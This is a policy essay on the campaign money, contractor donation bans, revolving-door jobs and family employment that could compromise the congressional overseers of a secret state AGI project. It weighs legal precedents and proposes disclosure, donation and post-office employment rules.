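The November results probably weakened this fear. Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. White argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that much of these groups' leverage comes from legislators' fear of their dominance, which has now diminished. Hashim expects in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that members will be less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that candidates who wanted AI safety rules were "far from silenced" even after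 June's primaries, in which Bores lost.

Legislators may now also have to worry about groups that campaign against AI companies' political influence. Two such groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed 10 candidates between them in the general election, and all 10 lost. Gage warns that most were Republicans in a terrible year for their party. Still, a member who had planned to go easy on an AI company might attribute the losses to the groups' opposition.

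If a committee chair cut a secret AI project's budget, the contractor's executives could pay for ads that attacked her over taxes or immigration and never mentioned AI. Voters wouldn't know why the ads were running, and the chair couldn't tell them because the contract would be classified. Her colleagues on the committee would know, and some might hesitate to support the next cut.

### The ban on contractors' gifts

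Congress has barred federal contractors from making political contributions since 1940. The current law, 52 U.S.C. 30119, covers anyone with a federal contract to provide services, goods, land or buildings, if the contract is paid for with money appropriated by Congress. From the start of negotiations until the work is finished or the talks end, a contractor may not give to a party, a political committee or a candidate, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use". The law sets no minimum amount and also forbids anyone to knowingly ask a contractor for a contribution.

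In *Wagner v. FEC*, three individual contractors challenged the ban. One was Wendy Wagner, a law professor whom a federal agency had hired to write a study. She argued that the law prevented her from giving even a small sum to a candidate, while the chief executive of a large defense contractor could give freely. In 2015 all 11 judges who heard the case at the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban. They said it was meant to prevent officials from trading contracts for donations and to protect merit as the basis for government work. They thought Congress had good grounds for both aims, given a long history of scandals in which officials had pressed contractors and public employees for money.

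The ban has four gaps that matter for an AI project, two of which are in Wagner's complaint. The law expressly allows a contractor to run a company PAC, and the contractor's executives may give their own money. Brockman could therefore legally give $12.5 million to a super PAC even if OpenAI could give nothing.

A corporate group can also give through a company that holds no contract. In 2012 Chevron gave $2.5 million to a super PAC supporting House Republicans. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, dismissed a complaint about the donation because a subsidiary held the contracts, not the parent company that gave the money.

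Finally, a company counts as a contractor under the Code of Federal Regulations only if its contract is with the federal government itself. An AI developer that sells to the Pentagon only through a cloud company may not count, even if it supplies the most important part of the project.

The FEC applies the ban to super PACs. In 2017 it fined Suffolk Construction, a builder with federal contracts, $34,000 for giving $200,000 to a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton. The fine was 17 percent of the gift, which a company competing for a billion-dollar contract might accept as a cost of doing business. It is also uncertain whether the ban on gifts to super PACs would survive in court, because the *Wagner* plaintiffs didn't challenge it and the judges didn't rule on it.

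Classified contracts make the ban hard to enforce. Suffolk's contracts were public, so an outsider could compare them with the super PAC's donor list. If a company's only federal contract were classified, its donation would look legal to journalists and the FEC.

### Do research agreements count as contracts?

The ban may not cover some of the Pentagon's most important AI suppliers, because the Pentagon often doesn't sign ordinary contracts with them. Its 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, worth up to $200 million each, were "other transactions" for developing prototypes. Congress created this kind of agreement so the Pentagon could work with companies that find normal procurement rules too slow or burdensome.

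The law on research agreements describes them as transactions "other than contracts, cooperative agreements, and grants", so a company could argue that having one doesn't make it a federal contractor.

A good counterargument is that the contribution ban has its own purpose. A company that receives $200 million in public money to build AI tools for the military is providing a service for pay, however the procurement code classifies the agreement. The court's reasons in *Wagner* apply equally to such a company, since officials choose it, decide whether to renew the agreement, and could ask for donations in return. A successful prototype can also lead to a large production contract without a new competition.

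No court seems to have decided the question, and a company's lawyers would probably advise caution. Many developers also sell to the government in other ways. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Even at that price, either company would be a contractor while it had an ordinary contract directly with an agency.

Congress could settle the matter by adding other transactions to section 30119. This would be worth doing before a state AGI project signs its first agreement, because the government prefers other transactions for research programs with private labs.

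### The rule for bond dealers

Regulators have already closed the gap for company PACs and executives in another industry, municipal bonds. Cities and states borrow money by selling bonds, and the officials who choose financial firms to handle the sales often don't ask for competing bids. By the early 1990s, many firms were giving campaign money to the mayors and treasurers who made these choices, a practice known as pay-to-play.

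In 1994 the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board, the industry's regulator, adopted Rule G-37. If a firm, its PAC or one of its municipal finance professionals gives to an official who can influence which firm a government hires to sell its bonds, or to a candidate for that official's post, the firm may not handle such sales for that government for two years. A professional may still give up to $250 per election to a candidate she is entitled to vote for.

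William Blount, a bond dealer who chaired Alabama's Democratic Party, argued that the rule violated his freedom of speech. In *Blount v. SEC* (1995), the same appeals court that later decided *Wagner* upheld it. The regulators had little direct proof of corrupt bargains, but the court wrote that "no smoking gun is needed" when a conflict of interest is obvious and corruption would be easy to hide. In 2009, Blount pleaded guilty to bribing an Alabama official to get bond business.

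A rule for a state AGI project could work the same way. If a company's PAC, or any executive or employee responsible for its government work, gave more than a small amount to a member of the Armed Services or Intelligence committees, the company could not receive new project contracts for two years. Applying the rule to everyone on those committees' public membership lists would avoid revealing who knew about the project. Unlike the current ban, the rule would also give the company a strong reason to police its executives' donations.

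The two-year penalty would be hard to use against a company the project couldn't replace. A city can easily hire another bond dealer, but if only one lab could build the system, barring it would hurt the government too. The lab's executives would know this and might not take the threat seriously. A fine of several times the donation, or a deduction from the company's fee, would be more credible.

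An angry employee could also sabotage his employer by making a forbidden gift so that it loses a contract. Rule G-37 reduces this risk by covering only certain employees and letting regulators grant exemptions. A project rule would need both features.

### What the First Amendment allows

Since *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976, the Supreme Court has let Congress limit contributions to candidates to prevent corruption but has protected independent spending as speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it extended that protection to corporations, reasoning that an ad can't be part of a corrupt exchange if the candidate didn't help plan it. An appeals court then ruled in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that Congress can't limit contributions to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible.

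The Court has also narrowed what counts as corruption. Under the lead opinion in *McCutcheon v. FEC* (2014), Congress may target only the exchange of official acts for money, or the appearance of it, and not the gratitude or access donors may receive. Kalla and Broockman's finding that donors get more meetings would therefore not be enough to justify a new limit, even though access may be the main thing donors get. A rule for project contractors would need to rest, as *Wagner* did, on the danger of trading contracts for donations.

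Lower courts have upheld fairly broad contribution bans on that basis. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld a Connecticut law that barred contributions from state contractors, their senior managers, and the managers' spouses and dependent children. The state had passed the law after a contracting scandal forced its governor out. The court struck down the parts that barred lobbyists from contributing and contractors from asking others to contribute. A federal rule could probably cover a lab's top executives and their households, but an executive might still be free to organize a fundraiser for a legislator who oversees the lab.

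A rule that applied only to current overseers would also let the lab's president give to an overseer's challenger but not to the overseer. This would make it easier to threaten overseers, and it might be unconstitutional. In *Davis v. FEC* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a law that set different contribution limits for candidates in the same race. Covering everyone running for an overseer's seat would be safer.

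Even so, an executive could still give $10 million to a super PAC that attacks the committee chair. Congress could try to ban such gifts as a condition of the contract, but the ban would be hard to defend in court after *SpeechNow.org*. A disclosure rule would be much easier to defend, because eight of the nine justices in *Citizens United* upheld disclosure rules for election advertising. Congress could require project contractors to report all political gifts by the company and its senior executives, including gifts to nonprofits. An ethics officer with clearance could then compare the reports with the committee's decisions.

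## Do later jobs and family employment create the same conflict?

A legislator who sells her shares and turns down campaign money from contractors can still hope one of them will hire her when she leaves office. The company might put her on its board, pay her to lobby, or give her stock. It might also employ her husband while she is still in Congress. A ban on owning shares would not cover most of these rewards.

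A future job is harder to regulate than a shareholding because a legislator may have nothing to disclose while in office. Suppose a legislator approves a lab's contract in 2027, retires in 2029, and joins the lab's board that year with $250,000 of stock. If nobody had promised her the seat, she had nothing to report in 2027, even if she had noticed that the lab was generous to retired legislators who had helped it.

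### What former members may do

A cooling-off period bars former House members from lobbying Congress for one year and former senators for two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel*.

The ban covers more than formal lobbying. According to the House Committee on Ethics' *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment* (2024), a former House member may not contact anyone in Congress on another person's behalf to influence official action. She may not ask a former colleague to meet her client, even if she won't attend, or to fund a friend's charity, even if she is working for free. If he calls to ask what her client thinks of a bill, she may not tell him. A violation can bring up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was willful.

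But she may take a job with a contractor the day after she leaves, and she may advise its lobbyists immediately, as long as they don't use her name when they lobby. Jon Kyl, a former Arizona senator, said in 2013 that there was a "huge amount of work" he could legally do during his two-year cooling-off period, according to Public Citizen's *Revolving Congress*.

A former legislator may also lobby the executive branch as soon as she leaves office, unless she represents a foreign government or foreign political party. This gap matters a great deal for a state AGI project because agencies award the contracts. A former overseer could call the program manager whose budget she approved a month earlier, and he would know that she still had friends on the committee.

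Senior staff have a narrower ban. The House Committee on Ethics (2024) applies it to former House employees who earned $130,500 or more. For a former committee aide, the ban generally lasts a year and covers only lobbying of her old committee.

### Talks about a future job

Rule XXVII in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Rules and Manual* requires members to report job talks to the ethics committee within three business days and to stand aside when there is even the appearance of a conflict.

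The House adopted the rule in 2007. In 2004, Public Citizen had filed a complaint about Billy Tauzin, a Louisiana congressman who had just helped pass a major Medicare drug law, after reports that he was discussing a job with the drug industry's trade group. The STOCK Act later extended the duty to senior House staff, according to the House ethics page *Future Employment and Recusal*, and to executive officials who file public financial reports, according to a regulation reprinted by CustomsMobile.

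Negotiations begin when there is "active interest on both sides". Sending a résumé or having an exploratory chat doesn't count. But if a company offers a retiring member a board seat and he replies that he is interested and will ask his family, he has three days to report the negotiations.

A member's report of job talks stays confidential unless he recuses himself from a matter, in which case he must also file it publicly. A member who decides that he has no conflict can therefore keep the talks from voters. He and the company can also avoid the rule by waiting until he has left office to discuss the job. They lose very little by waiting if both already expect the offer.

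### What companies pay for

Former senators are more likely to join a company's board than to register as lobbyists. In a 2015 article for the political science site Good Authority summarizing their research, Maxwell Palmer and Benjamin Schneer reported that over 45 percent of senators who had left office since 1992 had served on the board of a publicly traded company, while only 20 percent had registered as lobbyists. The board jobs were part-time and paid an average of $251,000 a year, and no cooling-off period applied to them.

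Companies might have wanted former senators and governors on their boards anyway, since someone who can win high office may also be a good director. Palmer and Schneer (2016), in *Capitol Gains*, therefore compared candidates for senator or governor who barely won with candidates who barely lost. Winning raised the chance of a later board seat by roughly 30 percent. In their summary, they put the gain in board income at more than $125,000 a year. This is good evidence that holding office has a market value, but it doesn't show that any senator did a company a favor to get a board seat.

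The results on committees are less solid, but they are relevant to AI oversight because intelligence and military committees would probably oversee a state AGI project. In the 2015 summary, only the Finance and Intelligence committees were associated with more board seats, while the published paper highlights finance and military committees. Senators also choose committees partly because of their interests and past careers, so companies may be paying for something the senators had before they joined the committee.

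Stricter lobbying rules may just change which jobs former officials take. Palmer and Schneer (2019), in *Postpolitical Careers*, found that tighter restrictions appeared to push them toward alternatives such as serving on boards. House members were the exception, as they were not more likely to join boards than to lobby.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that former Senate aides working as lobbyists lost 24 percent of their revenue when the senator they had worked for left office. The drop was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger if the senator had been senior. The senator's departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about subjects such as tax law, so much of the lost revenue was probably payment for access to the senator. *"Revolving Door" Lobbyists* (2010), by the same economists, put the loss at $177,000 a year, using an earlier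 estimate of 20 percent.

About three-quarters of the revenue remained, so clients evidently paid for expertise or other connections too. The study doesn't establish whether clients got the policies they wanted. An earlier version, *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, found similar losses for former House aides only if their old boss was senior or sat on a powerful committee. If access is worth most when few people have power over a decision, a former aide to one of 15 cleared overseers could charge a lot for that access.

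### Former legislators who work for AI companies

People leaving Congress can find plenty of AI work. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists now work on AI issues. Most of the jobs in this table come from a 2025 list by the journalist Lee Fang, who searched lobbying disclosures for former members (*Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*).

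| Former legislator | AI work | Position in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Burr, Republican | Lobbyist for Lazarus AI, which sells to the Pentagon | Chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee |
| Jeff Miller, Republican | Lobbyist for Palantir | House Armed Services and Intelligence committees |
| Chris Stewart, Republican | Lobbyist for Polygraf AI and Virtualitics | House Intelligence Committee |
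| Kevin Yoder, Republican | Lobbyist for Microsoft and BigBear.ai | House Appropriations Committee |
| Cheri Bustos, Democrat | Lobbyist for OpenAI | Led the House Democrats' campaign committee |
| Laphonza Butler, Democrat | Consultant to OpenAI | Senator from 2023 to 2024 |

Burr left the Senate in January 2023 and first registered as a lobbyist after his two-year lobbying ban ended. His firm, DLA Piper, also has OpenAI as a client, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. This arrangement is legal, and Lazarus has an obvious use for someone who understands how intelligence agencies buy technology.

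Kyrsten Sinema, an Arizona independent, left the Senate in January 2025 and joined the law and lobbying firm Hogan Lovells. That November she became co-chair of the AI Infrastructure Coalition with Garret Graves, a former Republican congressman from Louisiana. The coalition's members include Google, Meta, Microsoft and ExxonMobil, according to Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025). Kevin McCarthy, who belonged to the Gang of Eight when he was Speaker, founded a public affairs firm that has spoken for the coalition.

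Sinema and Graves said that America must "win the AI race against China" and needs the energy and regulations to do so. Sinema later told Fox News that China would program AI with Chinese values and that data centers were therefore important across the country. Many people who aren't paid by the industry agree with her. But her fees and her stated beliefs favor the same policies, so an outsider can't tell how much the money influences her position.

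In October 2025, former senator Kyrsten Sinema urged officials in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, to approve a large data center, warning that the federal government would soon take the decision away from them (Politico's *An ex-senator walks into a zoning meeting*). Emails in Phoenix New Times' *Kyrsten Sinema is getting paid to push for a Chandler data center* show that she had been pressing council members on the developer's behalf from her law firm email account. The federal ban doesn't cover lobbying a city. The council unanimously rejected the project, according to The Copper Courier's *Kyrsten Sinema says China is fueling opposition to AI data centers*.

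A stock ban would have made almost no difference to Sinema, who reported only $30,000 to $100,000 in assets when she left the Senate, all in two retirement accounts (Burke, 2026, *Kyrsten Sinema Has Become Schrödinger's Lobbyist*). Burke, who writes for a watchdog group, accuses her of making a mockery of the rules by working for these interests without registering as a lobbyist. Her cooling-off period runs until January 2027, and a photographer saw her arriving at the Capitol during Senate votes in November 2026. The visit alone doesn't show a violation, because former members may still visit and socialize, though the law bars her from trying to influence Congress for somebody else.

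### When a relative works for the company

In September 2026 OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, whose father, Chuck, leads the Senate Democrats and belongs to the Gang of Eight (Curi 2026, *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*). She handles its relations with governments in the Northeast (Zilber 2026, *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as Big Tech cozies up to Democrats*). She had been Amazon's top policy official in New York and had worked in the Obama White House, so OpenAI had good reasons to hire her regardless of who her father is. But he helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy, and his daughter may now benefit when OpenAI does.

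Neither the disclosure rules nor the main trading bills cover an adult daughter's pay and stock. It would be unfair to make her choose a career around her father's committee seat. A more reasonable rule would require a cleared member to tell an ethics officer about close relatives who work for likely contractors, and to recuse himself or herself from decisions that directly affect those relatives' jobs.

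A spouse's job creates a more direct conflict. Members must name a spouse's employer in their financial reports but don't have to say how much it pays. Both chambers also require members to bar their staff from lobbying contact with the member's spouse. Neither rule covers stock, which is often a large part of pay at AI companies.

Employers usually hand over this stock gradually, and the shares an employee will receive only if he stays are called unvested. Suppose an overseer's husband is an engineer at a lab that has promised him $400,000 of stock in four equal yearly parts. After a year he receives $100,000 and sells it. If the lab then wins the project and its shares double, the remaining $300,000 becomes $600,000, a gain of more than a year and a half of her salary. A rule that counted only the shares he owned would count none of this stock, because he has sold the shares he received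 and the rest are unvested.

When a committee screens a legislator whose husband works at an AI lab, it should count his unvested shares at their full current value. He can't sell them, so the couple would have to forfeit them or she would have to give up her seat, which requires a security clearance. Losing the seat seems fairer, since she could still serve on other committees. The lab could instead replace his unvested shares with fixed cash payments. That would work fairly well at a company as large as Google, but at a small lab that depended on a project she oversaw, he might lose his job if she voted to cancel it.

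### A ban on pay from project contractors

Congress could forbid former overseers to take pay or stock from the project's contractors for some years. The rules for procurement officials already provide a model. According to the Congressional Research Service, these officials face limits beyond the usual ones on lobbying. For example, an official who plays a leading part in a contract worth more than $10 million generally may not accept pay from the contractor for a year.

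One year would be too short for AI, but a longer ban could backfire if it only delayed the reward. Suppose a lab secretly promises a departing overseer shares that are worth $250,000 today, and will deliver them when her ban ends. Assume that each year there is a 20 percent chance that the promise falls through, perhaps because the executives who made it leave. If the shares grow at a rate g, the promise has an expected value after n years of:

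$250,000 × (0.8 × (1 + g))ⁿ

| Length of ban | Ordinary contractor, growing 8 percent a year | AI lab, growing 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $216,000 | $300,000 |
| 2 years | $187,000 | $360,000 |
| 5 years | $120,000 | $622,000 |

A five-year ban halves the value of the ordinary contractor's promise and more than doubles the value of the lab's. Anthropic's value rose by more than 50 percent in less than six months of 2026, though no company grows by 50 percent a year forever. The ban should therefore also cover any agreement to deliver shares later. If a legislator could receive only new shares, priced on the day she joined the company, she would gain nothing from its growth before then.

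With that loophole closed, a longer ban would weaken her reasons to help the lab. Executives would have more time to forget a favor, and her connections would be less valuable because more of her old colleagues would have left. Six years seems about right for the main contractors, because every Senate seat would come up for election in that time. However, there is limited evidence that such bans work. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Miller, 2025), a student thesis on state limits on legislators' later jobs, found mixed results.

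The ban would also have to cover pay that comes through an intermediary. Sinema works for a law firm and a coalition, not directly for Google, and a former overseer could work for a secret contractor in the same indirect way. Congress would need to pass a statute, since a chamber can't take a committee seat away from someone who has already left. To give labs their own reason to obey the ban, the agency could also write it into its contracts and make a lab repay part of its fee if it hired a former overseer too soon.

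### The cost in expertise

People who know the most about AI are the most likely to refuse these terms. An engineer elected to Congress at 40 may plan to return to her field, and six years away from the leading labs could end her technical career. She might decline the cleared seat, leaving the committee to rely on the project's own managers to explain the technology. The labs would also lose people who could tell them what Congress needs to know.

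Most other legislators would lose much less from the ban. It would rule out perhaps a few dozen companies, while thousands of others could still offer them board seats. It might even keep some experienced overseers in Congress. *The Lure of the Private Sector* (Egerod, 2021) found that good prospects outside politics lead some senators to leave.

Congress could make an exception for technical jobs that pay an ordinary salary, include no stock, and involve no dealings with the government. It could also compensate the people it restricts. Paying 15 former overseers a full congressional salary for two years would cost:

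15 × 2 × $174,000 = $5.22 million

That is about 0.05 percent of a $10 billion project. Voters might dislike paying former politicians not to work for AI companies, but the money would make it easier for someone without savings to accept the seat.
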